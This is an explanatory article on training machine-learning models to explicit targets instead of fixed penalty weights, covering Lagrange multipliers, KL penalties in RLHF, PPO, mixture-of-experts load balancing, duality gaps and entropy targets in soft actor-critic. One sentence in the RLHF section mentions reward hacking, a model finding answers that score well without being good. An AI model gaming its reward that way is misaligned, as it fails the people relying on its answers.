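# Replacing penalty weights with explicit targets in AI training

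## What a penalty weight and a target are

Training a machine-learning model means adjusting its parameters, the numbers that determine its behaviour, to improve a score. Developers usually care about more than one score. They want a chatbot that gives useful answers and rarely gives harmful ones, or a game-playing program that wins and still tries unfamiliar moves. Most training therefore pursues one quantity while limiting another. Developers commonly do this by setting a penalty weight, which fixes how much each unit of the secondary quantity counts against the main objective, and accepting whatever level results. Another common method is to set a target level for the secondary quantity and have an algorithm search for the weight that produces it.

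Researchers have replaced penalty weights with targets for several purposes in AI training, such as keeping a model's choices varied and limiting how often it gives harmful answers. The mathematics connecting weights and targets is old and fairly short, and an example with one variable shows most of it.

### Policies, rewards and distances

Many of these cases come from reinforcement learning, in which a model tries actions and receives a score, called the reward, for the results. The policy is the model seen as a rule that gives each possible action a probability. For a language model, the actions are tokens (words or fragments of words), and the policy gives each token a probability of coming next, given the text so far.

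Entropy measures how spread out those probabilities are. A policy that chooses between two moves with equal probability has an entropy of 0.69 nats (the unit used with natural logarithms), while one that makes the same move 99 times in 100 has an entropy of about 0.06 nats. Developers often want to keep entropy up because a policy that has settled on one move stops learning about the others.

KL divergence measures how much a trained policy differs from a reference model. For each choice the trained policy makes, we divide the probability it gives that choice by the probability the reference model gives it, then take the logarithm. The divergence is the average of these logarithms over the trained policy's choices, and it is zero when the two agree exactly. If the reference model gives two answers equal probability and the trained policy gives them 90% and 10%, the divergence is 0.37 nats.

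Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) applies this method to language models. Lambert (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, describes three steps: train a language model that can follow users' questions; collect people's preferences between answers and use them to train a reward model, which scores how good an answer is; then adjust the language model so that its answers score higher. Lambert notes that the reward model is at best a proxy for what people want, so the optimisation needs to be limited, usually by a penalty on KL divergence from the model before RLHF. According to *KL-regularization Itself is Differentially Private in Bandits and RLHF* (2025), the penalty is meant to prevent reward hacking, in which a model finds answers that score well without being good, and to preserve the model's command of language.

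### The two forms and the rule that joins them

Write f for the quantity that training should make small and g for the secondary quantity. The two forms then look like this:

| | Penalty weight | Target |
|---|---|---|
| Problem | minimise f + c·g | minimise f subject to g ≤ ε |
| The developer chooses | the weight c | the level ε |
| Training determines | the level of g | the weight on g |

Rewards can be written the same way with a minus sign, since maximising a reward is the same as minimising its negative. Lower limits can too. For example, keeping entropy above c is the same as keeping negative entropy below −c. The requirement g ≤ ε is called the constraint. The upper limit ε is often called a "budget" or "threshold", and the slack is the amount by which g is below ε.

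The weight c and the limit ε specify different things. A limit of 10 nats on KL divergence states how far the finished model may drift. A weight of 0.05 deducts 0.05 points of reward per nat, which doesn't show how far the model will drift. Ramirez, Hashemizadeh and Lacoste-Julien (2025), in *Position*, make this argument against fixed weights in general. They note that f and g may have different units, so a weight has no meaning on its own, whereas a limit has the same units as the quantity it restricts. They think a penalty may be more natural when a developer merely prefers less of something and no particular level separates acceptable from unacceptable.

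The algorithm that finds the weight starts from an expression containing both f and the constraint:

L = f + λ·(g − ε), with λ never below zero.

Here λ is the multiplier, a weight that the algorithm adjusts. The problem can be treated as a game between two players, one choosing the model's parameters to make L small and the other choosing λ to make L large. If g exceeds ε, the λ player can raise L without limit, so the parameter player has to avoid those settings. If g is below ε, λ multiplies a negative number, so the λ player sets λ to zero, which leaves only f. The parameter player therefore minimises f among the settings that satisfy g ≤ ε, which is the target form of the problem.

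Neural networks are too large for anyone to solve this game outright, so training takes small steps instead. When λ rises by one unit, L changes by g − ε. A step uphill for the λ player is therefore

λ ← max(0, λ + η·(g − ε)),

where η is a step size. If g exceeds its limit, the weight goes up. If there is slack, the weight comes down, and it stops at zero, since a negative weight would reward the model for producing more of what the developer wanted to limit. (Where the quantity must equal a level exactly, misses in both directions count and the multiplier may go negative.) Between these updates the model's parameters take an ordinary training step on f + λ·g, just as they would under a penalty, because the term λ·ε does not depend on the parameters at all.

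Ramirez and colleagues observe that the penalty form is a special case of this procedure. When η is zero, the multiplier λ stays at its starting value c and acts as a fixed penalty weight.

### One example, worked twice

Suppose we want to minimize f = (x − 3)² while keeping g = x at or below a target of 1. Minimizing f alone gives x = 3. If we add a penalty with weight λ on g, the slope of the combined objective is 2(x − 3) + λ, which is zero at x = 3 − λ/2. Bringing x down to 1 therefore requires a weight of 4.

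The update finds this number without anyone supplying it. Start at λ = 0, take a step size of 1, and let x settle fully after each change. At first x is 3, which is 2 over the limit, so λ becomes 2. Now x is 2, still 1 over, and λ becomes 3. Then x is 1.5 and λ becomes 3.5. The remaining distance halves every round, and λ closes in on 4. A developer who had fixed the weight at 4 from the beginning would have got x = 1 as well. (That agreement owes something to the tidy shape of the problem; for less well-behaved functions there may be no fixed weight that gives the target's answer.)

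If the main objective is doubled, so that f = 2(x − 3)², the weighted slope becomes 4(x − 3) + λ, and x settles at 3 − λ/4. The fixed weight of 4 then gives x = 2, twice the level the developer wanted. The target still gives x = 1, with a multiplier of 8.

A developer can double the main objective without noticing, by switching to a reward model whose scores spread twice as widely. Stooke, Achiam and Abbeel (2020), in *Responsive Safety in Reinforcement Learning by PID Lagrangian Methods*, explain that multiplying all rewards by a constant leaves the best policy within the cost limit unchanged, but the multiplier must be multiplied by the same constant. When they scaled the rewards of simulated robots up or down by a factor of ten, learning unfolded very differently, because the step size and the starting weight had not changed along with the rewards. Similarly, in the small example, restarting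 the doubled problem from λ = 4 with the old step size moves λ to 5, 5.75 and 6.31, closing a quarter of the remaining distance each round instead of half. A target fixes where training should end up, but how quickly it gets there still depends on scale. To make the learning curves nearly match, Stooke and colleagues also had to rebalance the sizes of the reward and cost gradients.

The two forms also give different results when the limit is loose. If the target is x ≤ 5, the multiplier falls to zero and x goes to 3, where f is smallest. A fixed weight of 4 on the original problem still pushes x down to 1, even if 3 is acceptable.

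### Correcting as a thermostat does

Engineers studied such rules long before anyone used them to train neural networks. Control theory deals with devices that measure something, compare it with a desired value, and act on the difference. Two of its standard corrections appear repeatedly in work on multipliers.

Suppose a room should be kept at 20°C while it is 0°C outside, and it loses 0.1 kilowatts of heat for every degree by which it is warmer than the air outdoors. Holding it at 20°C then takes 2 kilowatts. A proportional controller sets the heater's output in proportion to the shortfall, say 1 kilowatt for each degree below 20°C. It can't hold the room at 20°C, because the shortfall there is zero and so is the heating. The room settles about 1.8 degrees short, where the heating matches the heat escaping. Doubling the response to 2 kilowatts per degree cuts the gap to just under one degree,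 but no finite response removes it.

An integral controller adds up the shortfall over time and sets the heating in proportion to the running total. While the room is too cold, the total and the heating both grow. They settle only when the shortfall is zero, and by then the total is large enough to hold the heating at 2 kilowatts.

The multiplier update is integral correction. Each step adds η·(g − ε) to λ, so λ is a running total of past violations, except that λ cannot fall below zero. This is why the example ends at x = 1. A purely proportional rule, λ = 4·(x − 1), would have left x at 1.67, and raising the 4 to 20 would have brought x down only to 1.18.

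Accumulation has a drawback, since a total that built up during a long violation takes time to run down, and g can overshoot or swing back and forth in the meantime. Stooke and colleagues therefore add a proportional term to the multiplier, which becomes

λ = max(0, K_P·(g − ε) + K_I·(sum of past values of g − ε)),

with K_P and K_I setting the strength of each part. The proportional term responds at once and disappears when the violation does; the sum remains to hold the level. Their full method has a derivative term too, which reacts to how fast g is rising. Sohrabi, Ramirez and colleagues (2024), in *On PI Controllers for Updating Lagrange Multipliers in Constrained Optimization*, keep the proportional and integral terms and feed the proportional one a moving average of the violation instead of the latest reading.

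### What counts as a target

Training to a target involves a measured quantity, a stated level for that quantity, and a rule that adjusts training to reach that level. A Lagrange multiplier is one way to do this, but engineers have invented many others. Some familiar techniques have only one or two of these three features.

An early version of Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO), a widely used reinforcement-learning algorithm, has all three. PPO updates a policy several times on one batch of experience, so it has to keep the policy from moving too far before it collects the next batch. *Proximal Policy Optimization Algorithms* (Schulman et al., 2017) describes a variant that penalizes the KL divergence between the old policy and the new one. The old policy here is the one from just before the update, whereas in RLHF the reference is usually the model from before the whole training stage. After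 each round, the algorithm measures the divergence. It halves the weight if the divergence is below the target by more than a factor of 1.5, and doubles the weight if the divergence is above the target by more than that factor. The weight therefore follows the measurement, even though the method doesn't use a Lagrangian. On a logarithmic scale, the rule is integral correction with a fixed step.

A weight that changes on a preset schedule is still a penalty weight. Suppose a developer lowers the weight on entropy steadily to zero over a training run. The weight changes, as a multiplier would, but the changes depend only on time. If entropy collapses in the first hour, the weight keeps falling as planned, and the developer has not set a level that entropy should reach. The case is less clear when a developer repeats whole training runs with different weights until entropy reaches a desired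 level. That developer has a target and corrects towards it, but only between runs. Algorithms that adjust the weight within a run to reach a target, as later versions of soft actor-critic do for entropy, clearly count as using explicit targets.

**Clipping.** The better-known form of PPO drops the KL penalty. For every sampled action, it computes the ratio between the new probability and the old one, and the objective stops improving once that ratio moves beyond a set range, typically 0.2 either side of 1, as *KLip-PPO* (2026) describes. If an action turned out better than expected, raising its probability by 20% improves the objective, and raising it further adds nothing. Clipping therefore has a measured quantity and a number that looks much like a stated level, but it fails the definition because its rule only removes the incentive to go further. It does nothing to bring a ratio back,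 and updates made for other actions can still push the ratio out of range, since all actions share the same parameters. *Truly Proximal Policy Optimization* (2019) proves that PPO bounds neither the ratio nor the KL divergence, and that even a bound on the ratio would not necessarily bound the divergence. Failing the definition doesn't make clipping a worse technique, and Schulman and colleagues found in their own experiments that the KL penalty performed worse than clipping.

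**Stopping at a given KL.** Clipping does not enforce a limit on KL divergence, so programmers often add one. The robot-control method in *Universal Morphology Control via Contextual Modulation* (2023) estimates the KL divergence before each small update and ends the current round of updates once the estimate passes a threshold. *A Closed-Loop Non-Asymptotic Convergence Analysis of PPO with Learned Critics and Clipping* (2026) describes combining clipping with this kind of stopping as common in modern implementations. A developer can also end an entire RLHF run when the model has drifted a chosen distance from where it began. Stopping counts as a target because it has all three marks of one, though in a crude form. In effect, the weight on KL is zero up to the limit and infinite beyond it. Until training reaches the limit, KL has no influence on its direction, so the policy may use up the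 allowed KL on changes that bring little reward. With a multiplier, each change would have to raise the reward enough to offset the penalty on the KL it adds. The policy can also overshoot the limit slightly, since the check comes only between updates.

**Balancing the load among experts.** Many large language models have a mixture-of-experts design, in which each layer contains many sub-networks, called experts, and a router sends each token to a few of them. The load tends to become uneven, because an expert that receives more tokens learns faster and so attracts still more, while others sit idle on expensive hardware. The older remedy is to put a penalty weight on uneven use. Wang, Gao and colleagues (2024), in *Auxiliary-Loss-Free Load Balancing Strategy for Mixture-of-Experts*, tried weights from 0.01 down to zero and found none that worked well. Small weights let the load collapse onto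 a few experts, and large ones made the model noticeably worse at predicting text.

Their alternative gives every expert a bias, a number that the router adds to the expert's score when deciding where to send a token. After each batch, the algorithm counts the tokens each expert received. It lowers the bias of experts above the average load by a small fixed step (0.001 in the main experiments) and raises the bias of experts below it by the same amount. In a model with one billion parameters, the busiest expert exceeded the average load by 4%, compared with 72% with a penalty weight of 0.001. Prediction also improved slightly, with perplexity, a measure of prediction error, falling from 9.56 to 9.50. The Chinese company DeepSeek then used the method for a far larger model (*DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report*, 2024).

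The marks here are the token counts, the equal share and the bias update. The case is awkward because no weight in the training objective changes. The bias affects only which experts the router selects, and the model's parameters receive no gradient from it. Han and Zhong (2025), in *A Theoretical Framework for Auxiliary-Loss-Free Load Balancing of Sparse Mixture-of-Experts*, resolve this by writing routing as a constrained problem. The router maximises the match between tokens and experts, subject to each expert receiving exactly KT/E tokens, where T is the number of tokens, K the number of experts per token and E the number of experts. An expert's bias is then the multiplier on its load constraint, applied in the router instead of the objective, and DeepSeek's rule updates that multiplier with an unusual step size.

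Control theory also explains the problem with the older penalty. According to *Rethinking MoE Load Balancing as Feedback Control* (Hou and Yurtsever, 2026), a weighted balancing loss behaves like the proportional heater. If predicting text well pulls towards uneven routing, the penalty can offset that pull only while some imbalance remains. Increasing the weight reduces the imbalance but never eliminates it. The bias accumulates, so it can offset the pull even at perfect balance.

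A rule with a target can still work badly. In *ID Balancing*, Jin, Qiu and colleagues (2026) worked on Alibaba's Qwen models and tested an extreme design that sends each token to 3 of 768 experts. Over the last thousand steps, DeepSeek's rule kept the load more even than the penalty weight did. The busiest expert averaged 73% above its fair share, against 148% with the penalty. But at the rule's worst moment, one expert exceeded the limit by 211 times its fair share, compared with 71 times under the penalty. DeepSeek's rule adjusts by a fixed step, so it responds no faster to a huge error than to a tiny one. Jin and colleagues propose a replacement that scales the step with the error and adds an extra push whenever an imbalance is getting worse. This cut the worst spike to less than half that of the best rival method.

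DeepSeek-V3's developers still used a penalty alongside the biases. They kept a balancing loss with an extremely small weight to guard against uneven routing within a single sequence of text, which counts taken over a whole batch can miss.

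## When a weight and a target give the same result

Every result a developer gets from a fixed weight also solves some target problem. Suppose x₀ minimises f + c·g, with c at zero or above. If another setting had a lower f and no higher g, its weighted sum would be lower too, and x₀ would not be the minimiser. So x₀ minimises f among all settings with g ≤ g(x₀). Everett (1963), in *Generalized Lagrange Multiplier Method for Solving Problems of Optimum Allocation of Resources*, proved this for arbitrary functions over any set of settings, including discrete sets.

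Going from a target to a weight is harder. The developer starts with a limit ε and needs a weight for which the minimiser has g equal to ε. Brooks and Geoffrion (1966) pointed out in *Finding Everett's Lagrange Multipliers by Linear Programming* that no such weight exists for many practical problems.

### Convex problems

A function is convex if the line segment joining any two points of its graph never passes below the graph. The parabola (x − 3)² is convex, and so is a straight line. Wherever the slope of a convex function is zero, the function is at its lowest value.

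Ramirez and colleagues state the standard result. Let f and g be smooth and convex, let x* solve the target problem at a point away from the edge of the permitted settings, and let λ* be the multiplier there. Then x* is a minimiser of the weighted sum f + λ*·g. At x* the multiplier balances the slopes of f and g, so the slope of the sum is zero. The sum is convex because λ* is not negative, so any point where its slope is zero is a minimiser.

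The weighted sum can have other minimisers besides the target's answer. Suppose we want x as large as possible between 0 and 3, subject to x ≤ 1, so that f = −x and g = x. The weighted sum is lowest at x = 3 if the weight is below 1, and at x = 0 if it is above 1. At a weight of exactly 1, which is the multiplier, the sum is zero everywhere, so the weighted problem can't distinguish the right answer, x = 1, from any other value. If f curves strictly upwards, as (x − 3)² does, there are no ties, and the multiplier gives only the target's answer.

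The result also assumes that a multiplier exists. For example, if we minimise x subject to x² ≤ 0, the only possible solution is x = 0. The penalised version, x + λx², is lowest at x = −1/(2λ), which approaches zero as λ grows but never reaches it. The usual safeguard is Slater's condition, which requires at least one setting to be strictly within the limit.

The theorem guarantees that a suitable weight exists, but the developer can find its value only by solving the target problem or by trying weights until one gives the target level. The weight also changes with the limit: in the earlier example with f = (x − 3)², relaxing the limit from 1 to 2 halves the required weight, from 4 to 2.

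### A problem that no weight solves

Ramirez and colleagues give a non-convex example, adapted from Degrave and Korshunova, in which no fixed weight works. The task is to minimise cos x subject to sin x ≤ ε, with x between 0 and π/2 and ε between 0 and 1. Over that range cos x falls as sin x rises, so the best choice is the largest x that the limit permits, x = arcsin ε. With ε = 0.5, this is x = π/6 (about 0.52), where cos x is about 0.866.

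Now try a fixed weight c and minimise cos x + c·sin x. The second derivative is −cos x − c·sin x, which is negative throughout the interior, so the graph is a hump, and a hump is lowest at one of its ends. At x = 0 the sum equals 1, and at x = π/2 it equals c. Three cases follow:

| Weight | Minimiser | Level of sin x | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| c < 1 | π/2 | 1 | breaks the limit |
| c > 1 | 0 | 0 | meets the limit, with the worst possible cos x |
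| c = 1 | 0 and π/2 tie | 0 or 1 | one or the other |

Using the multiplier as the weight doesn't help. For ε = 0.5 the multiplier is ε/√(1 − ε²), or 0.577, and it does make the slope zero at π/6. But on a hump the point of zero slope is the top. The weighted sum there is 1.155, the highest value on the whole interval, against 0.577 at π/2. (An algorithm that keeps adjusting the weight can still settle at arcsin ε if it damps the adjustments. The weight it ends on would not have led there if a developer had fixed it from the start.)

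Plotting each setting as a point, with g on the horizontal axis and f on the vertical, shows why the failure happens. The trade-off curve gives the lowest f available at each level of g. All points with the same value of f + c·g lie on a straight line with slope −c, so minimising the weighted sum means finding the lowest such line that still touches the curve. If the curve bulges towards the origin, lines of different slopes touch it at different places and can reach all of it. Here the curve is a quarter circle from (0, 1) to (1, 0) that bulges away from the origin, so the lowest line touches it only at its ends.

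A string stretched tightly underneath the curve traces its convex envelope. For the quarter circle, the envelope is the straight segment between its ends. Ramirez and colleagues explain that fixed weights can reach only the points of a trade-off curve that lie on its envelope. At ε = 0.5, the envelope has height 0.5 and the curve has height 0.866. The difference, 0.366, is the duality gap. For any weight λ, the minimum of f + λ·(g − ε) is a lower bound on the target problem's answer, and the gap is how far the best such bound falls below that answer.

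Whether a weight and a target give the same result depends on the shape of the curve, so f and g don't need to be convex. If we replace x by x³ in the earlier example, f becomes (x³ − 3)², which is not convex, but the attainable pairs of f and g stay the same, and a weight of 4 still gives g = 1. This matters for neural networks because their scores are never convex in their parameters. Unfortunately, a developer can't easily check the curve's shape around ε, because finding the points there means solving the constrained problem.

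The failure can also occur without trigonometric functions. *Revisiting Scalarization in Multi-Task Learning* (2023) examines networks trained on several tasks at once by minimising a weighted sum of the tasks' errors. A result is Pareto-optimal if no task can improve without another getting worse. Even for two-layer linear networks, which only multiply their input by one matrix and then another, varying the weights does not in general reach every Pareto-optimal result.

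### Tossing a coin

Brooks and Geoffrion also describe avoiding the problem by choosing at random between settings and applying the objective and the limit to the averages. In the cosine example, picking x = 0 or x = π/2 with equal probability gives an average sin x of 0.5, exactly on the limit. The average cos x is also 0.5, much better than the 0.866 of the best single setting. Mixtures add the straight segment under the bulge, so the trade-off curve matches its envelope and the gap closes.

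Choosing at random between solutions to meet a target is legitimate only where the developer cares about the average. A coin toss between an empty model and one twice the permitted size meets a phone's memory limit on average, but the larger model still doesn't fit. Random choice suits reinforcement learning better, because a policy already gives each action a probability and is scored by its average reward.

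Paternain, Chamon and colleagues (2019), in *Constrained Reinforcement Learning Has Zero Duality Gap*, turned this into a theorem. They consider a policy that maximises one long-run reward while keeping others above stated levels. The problem is not convex in the policy, because the chance of reaching a later situation is a product of many action probabilities. They therefore describe each policy by its occupation measure, the share of time it spends in each combination of situation and action, with later steps counting for less. The argument then runs as follows:

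1. Every long-run reward is a plain weighted average over the occupation measure, so it is linear in that measure.
2. The set of occupation measures is convex. If two policies are available, some third policy has exactly the average of their measures.
3. That third policy therefore earns the average of their rewards, on the main objective and on every limited quantity.
4. So the trade-off curve cannot bulge the wrong way, and the duality gap is zero, provided that rewards are bounded and some policy meets every limit with slack.

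One experiment used a small grid where an agent had to cross one of two bridges to reach a goal. The shorter route used an unsafe bridge, which the agent had to avoid with 99% probability. When an exact shortest-path algorithm found the best route for each value of the multiplier, the gap was effectively zero.

A zero gap means that the right weight gives the right value, but training with that weight may not produce the right policy. The same four researchers showed this in *State Augmented Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (Calvo-Fullana, Paternain and colleagues, 2021), using the example of an agent that moves between a base and two sites. From the base it must go to one of the sites, and from a site it can stay or return to the base. It has to spend at least a third of its time at each site and as much of the rest as possible at the base. Flipping a fair coin at every step to choose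 between the two available moves solves this, because the agent then spends a third of its time in each place.

Suppose instead that the agent earns 1 point for each step at the base and a fixed weight for each step at a site. If both weights are below 1, the agent returns to base as often as it can, which is half the time, and the sites get too little time. If one site's weight is above 1 and above the other's, the agent stays at that site forever. The coin-tossing policy is optimal only when both weights equal 1, and then every other policy is optimal too, because every step earns 1 point. This is the same tie as in the straight-line example. Calvo-Fullana and colleagues expect such ties to be widespread. A problem with a single weighted reward always has an optimal policy that never randomises, but a constrained problem often needs one that does, so at the right weight the two kinds of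 policy must tie.

Their remedy is to keep adjusting the multiplier while the agent runs. When a site has had too little attention, its multiplier rises until the agent switches to it, then falls again. The agent's behavior meets the requirements on average over time, but no single policy along the way does, which is a problem for anyone who wants to stop training and keep one policy.

### A KL penalty breaks the ties

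RLHF usually avoids this trouble because of its penalty on KL divergence from the reference model. Huang, Li and colleagues (2024), in *One-Shot Safety Alignment for Large Language Models via Optimal Dualization*, study a model that maximises reward, minus β times the KL divergence, while improving on the reference model's safety score by a required margin. Write h for the safety score less the level it has to reach. For any multiplier λ, one policy is best:

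π(answer) ∝ π_ref(answer) · exp((reward + λ·h)/β).

The optimal policy for a given weight λ takes the reference model's probabilities and raises those of answers with a high combined score. Because each λ has only one such policy, the right fixed weight gives exactly the same policy as the explicit target, as long as some policy meets the requirement with a margin.

For example, a prompt might have two possible answers that are equally likely under the reference model. One is useful and harmful, with a reward of 1 and a harm of 1, and the other scores 0 on both. The limit on average harm is 0.3. Without the KL penalty, the model always gives the harmful answer if the weight on harm is below 1 and never gives it if the weight is above 1. With β = 0.1, a weight of 1.085 makes the model give the harmful answer 30% of the time, which meets the limit. That share is still sensitive to the weight,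 falling from 90% to 10% as the weight rises from 0.78 to 1.22. A smaller β narrows this range of weights until the model again switches abruptly between always and never giving the harmful answer.

Huang and colleagues use the equivalence to turn a target back into a weight. They sample answers from the reference model, score them, and use the scores to calculate the λ that would meet the safety margin. Then they train the language model once, with that λ fixed. This lets a developer state a target and still run an ordinary penalised training job.

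### What remains with neural networks

These results range over all possible policies, and a developer can train only the policies that a particular network can represent. Paternain and colleagues bound the damage. Suppose the network can match any policy's action probabilities to within ν in every situation. The best value obtainable from weights then falls short of the true optimum by at most

(B₀ + Λ·B) · ν/(1 − γ).

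B₀ and B are the largest sizes of the main and the limited rewards, Λ is the sum of the multipliers for a slightly tightened version of the problem, and γ is the discount factor, which sets how much later rewards count. With γ at 0.99, the bound multiplies the network's error by 100. The bound also grows when limits are hard to meet, because such limits need large multipliers. The bridge experiment used cruder policies that had to act the same way across blocks of neighbouring squares. The gap widened as the blocks grew, and with very large blocks the agent could not learn a successful route.

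*ConstrainedSQL* (2025), which trains language models to write database queries, reaches a similar conclusion. The problem is convex over all distributions of answers, because average scores are linear in the probabilities and KL divergence is convex in them. With a network, the gap depends mainly on how well the network covers the space of policies. Perfect coverage would bring the gap to zero, even though the problem is non-convex in the parameters. As in the x³ example, the parameters would then only relabel the same attainable results.

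The coverage condition is the weak point, since Paternain and colleagues concede that most networks in their field do not meet it. Those networks output only the mean of a distribution over actions, and sometimes its variance. A language model is more likely to meet the condition because it gives every token its own probability, but nobody has measured ν for one. *Provably Convergent Primal-Dual DPO for Constrained LLM Alignment* (2025) proves guarantees for a method of training on preference data under a cost limit, but leaves policies represented by neural networks to future work because the problem can then be non-convex.

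The theorems also compare the best possible solutions, which training may not find. Paternain and colleagues have to assume that the learning algorithm gets close to the best policy for each multiplier. In *Provable Last-Iterate Convergence for Multi-Objective Safe LLM Alignment via Optimistic Primal-Dual*, Li, Ju and Shroff (2026) add that standard multiplier methods often guarantee only that the average of the policies visited during training is good, while developers deploy the last one. Averaging the policies' network parameters would not produce the average policy.

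For language models, then, the equivalence is a reasonable approximation. It has some practical support, since Huang and colleagues found that their calculation predicted well how much safer the trained models became. The cosine example matters more where randomising makes no sense, as with limits on a model's size.

### When the developer is unsure of the costs

So far, the weight and the target have been set for the same problem, with full knowledge of it. Weitzman (1974), in *Prices vs. Quantities*, asked what happens without that knowledge. A planner wants a producer to make the right amount of something, such as clean air. The planner can set a price per unit and let the producer choose the amount, or order an amount directly. With full knowledge and the usual convexity assumptions, both methods give the same result. At the best amount, one more unit costs as much as it is worth, so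 the planner can either order that amount or set the price at that cost.

Suppose the cost of one more unit then turns out to be higher than expected by θ. If that cost rises with output at rate C″, and the value of one more unit falls with output at rate b, the ideal response is to cut output by θ/(C″ + b). Under a fixed order, output stays the same when it should fall, and the producer absorbs the extra cost. Under a fixed price, the producer cuts output by θ/C″, which is too much, because each remaining unit has become more valuable and the price does not reflect it. The ratio of the price's error to the order's error is b/C″, so the price does better when b is smaller than C″, and the order does better when b is larger.

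Weitzman's formula for the expected advantage of the price is

Δ = σ²·(C″ − b)/(2C″²),

where σ² is the variance of θ. The planner's uncertainty about benefits drops out, since it hurts both instruments equally (unless it is correlated with the uncertainty about costs). The formula is also lopsided. When C″ is close to zero, a small error in the price produces a huge error in the amount, and Δ plunges. Weitzman concluded that prices can be a disastrous choice far more often than quantities can.

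This applies to AI training by analogy. A penalty weight resembles a price on each unit of harm, a target resembles an ordered quantity, and the usefulness a model loses when training makes it less harmful resembles the unknown cost. Suppose a developer expects that when harm is at h, one more unit of harm adds 30 − h points of usefulness. A weight of 20 and a target of 10 then give the same model. If the true figure on new training data is 35 − h, the fixed weight lets harm rise to 15, while the target holds harm at 10 and its multiplier rises to 25.

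Which is better depends on the damage that harm does. If it rises evenly, every unit might cost 20 points. If it rises sharply, a unit might cost 20 points at a level of 10 and a further 9 points for each unit beyond that. Measured against the ideal response, the losses are:

| | Weight of 20 | Limit of 10 |
|---|---|---|
| Harm after the change | 15 | 10 |
| Loss if damage rises evenly | 0 | 12.5 |
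| Loss if damage rises sharply | 101.25 | 1.25 |

Mildly unhelpful phrasing might be an even harm, where a little more is only a little worse. With a penalty weight, training can accept some of it when the answer becomes useful enough in return. Weitzman's example of a sharp harm, which jumps at a threshold, is the amount of pollution that makes a river just unfit for swimming. Instructions for a weapon might behave similarly, if an answer is unusable only because a few steps are missing.

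The analogy fails in two places. First, a producer's higher costs are real, so responding to them makes some sense, but in training the counterpart of those costs may change only because a new reward model spreads its scores more widely. Under a fixed weight, the level of harm then drifts with no benefit, which favours the target whatever the shape of the damage curve. Second, Weitzman's planner cannot change a choice for some time, whereas a developer can measure the finished model and train again. If revising were free and instant, the choice between a weight and a target would no longer matter.

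Weitzman also considered many producers of the same good. Separate quotas force each producer to make a set amount however expensive that is, while a common price shifts production towards those who can make it cheaply. In a footnote, he describes a scheme by the economist J. H. Dales that combines the two. The government fixes total pollution and lets firms trade the rights to pollute. A limit on average harm across all prompts works in much the same way. The developer fixes the total, and the multiplier, which is the same for every prompt, plays the role of the common price. Training therefore removes harm where doing so reduces usefulness least.

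## Entropy targets

A reinforcement-learning policy can't learn from an action it never tries. If the best action doesn't come up, training reinforces the best of the actions that do, and each round makes the untried action less likely. *On Entropy Control in LLM-RL Algorithms* (Shen, 2025) gives the example of a language model that gets stuck writing answers in the right format with the wrong content. An entropy bonus counters this by adding the policy's entropy, multiplied by a weight α called the temperature, to the reward. A policy that keeps trying several actions can then outscore a policy that settles on a single action early.

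### Why the right weight depends on the rewards

For a single decision, the best policy under an entropy bonus gives each action a probability proportional to exp(reward/α), so only the ratio of reward to temperature matters. Suppose the temperature is 0.5 and there are two actions:

| Rewards of the two actions | Probability of the better one | Entropy in nats |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 and 0 | 55% | 0.69 |
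| 1 and 0 | 88% | 0.37 |
| 10 and 0 | almost 100% | almost 0 |

At the same temperature, the policy can be nearly random, moderately exploratory or nearly deterministic, depending only on the units of the reward. With rewards of 10 and 0, a developer would have to raise the temperature to 5 to get the policy in the middle row.

Haarnoja, Zhou and colleagues (2018), in *Soft Actor-Critic Algorithms and Applications*, note that ordinary reinforcement learning doesn't have this problem, since multiplying every reward by ten doesn't change which policy is best. They add that the size of the rewards also changes during training, which makes tuning harder. If a robot falls over whatever it does, all its actions earn similar rewards. Once it can walk, good and bad steps lead to very different rewards, and the temperature that worked earlier may be too low to keep the policy exploring.

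### The entropy floor in soft actor-critic

Soft actor-critic trains two kinds of network. The actor is the policy, and the critic estimates how much reward, entropy bonuses included, will follow from each action. The algorithm stores its experience and learns from it many times over, which suits robots, whose experience is slow and expensive to collect. The first version had a fixed temperature, and a poor choice could badly hurt performance. In the second version, Haarnoja, Zhou and their co-workers replaced the bonus with a requirement. The policy has to earn as much reward as it can while keeping its average entropy at or above a target H̄ at every time step t:

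maximise E[Σ r(s_t, a_t)] subject to E[−log π(a_t | s_t)] ≥ H̄ for every t.

Here s_t is the state the policy observes, and a_t is the action it takes. The average of −log π is the entropy.

They solve this backwards, starting from the last step, where only the immediate reward r is left to collect. Adding a multiplier α for the floor gives

min over α ≥ 0 of max over π of E[r − α·log π] − α·H̄.

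This problem has the same solution as the constrained problem, which is convex in the action probabilities. The inner maximisation is the ordinary entropy-bonus problem, so its solution is the exponential policy from the table. The temperature is now the multiplier on the entropy constraint.

Substituting that policy into the expression gives a function of α alone, called the dual. The slope of the dual is the policy's entropy minus the target H̄, so the dual is lowest where the two are equal. With rewards of 1 and 0 and a target of 0.5 nats, this happens at a temperature of about 0.72, where the policy picks the better action 80% of the time. With rewards of 10 and 0, the temperature is about 7.2 and the policy is the same.

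The value of the last step, including its entropy bonus, then becomes part of the critic's estimate for the step before, where the same argument applies, and so on back to the start. Strictly, every step gets its own temperature. Haarnoja and colleagues simplify by using one policy, one critic function and one temperature throughout, and they train the temperature on the loss

J(α) = E[−α·log π(a|s) − α·H̄].

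The gradient is again entropy minus target, so a training step is

α ← α − η·(entropy − H̄).

This is the usual multiplier update for a lower limit on entropy. In theory, the policy should converge before each temperature step, but the algorithm alternates single steps on the policy and the temperature. The known guarantees for this shortcut assume convexity, which neural networks lack, but Haarnoja and his co-workers report that it still worked in practice.

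For a finite set of actions, entropy equals the logarithm of the number of actions minus the KL divergence from a uniformly random policy. An entropy bonus is therefore a KL penalty with that random policy as the reference, and it breaks ties the same way as the penalty in RLHF. In principle, the right fixed temperature would give the same policy as an entropy target. The target is useful in practice because it provides a way to find that temperature and adjust it as the rewards change.

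### Why the floor applies to an average

The entropy floor applies to the average over states, so entropy can differ from one state to another. Haarnoja and colleagues reject fixing entropy at the same value in every state because a policy should explore where the best action is uncertain and act more deterministically where it is clear.

Suppose a policy spends half its time in a state where two actions are equally good, and half in a state where the wrong action loses 5 points. At a temperature of 1, it chooses evenly in the first state and makes the mistake 0.7% of the time in the second. Its entropy averages 0.37 nats, and it loses about 0.03 points per visit to the second state. If the developer required 0.37 nats in every state, the policy would have to make the mistake 12% of the time, losing 0.6 points per visit. Using a single temperature, like the common price in Weitzman's analysis,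 puts the randomness where it loses the fewest points.

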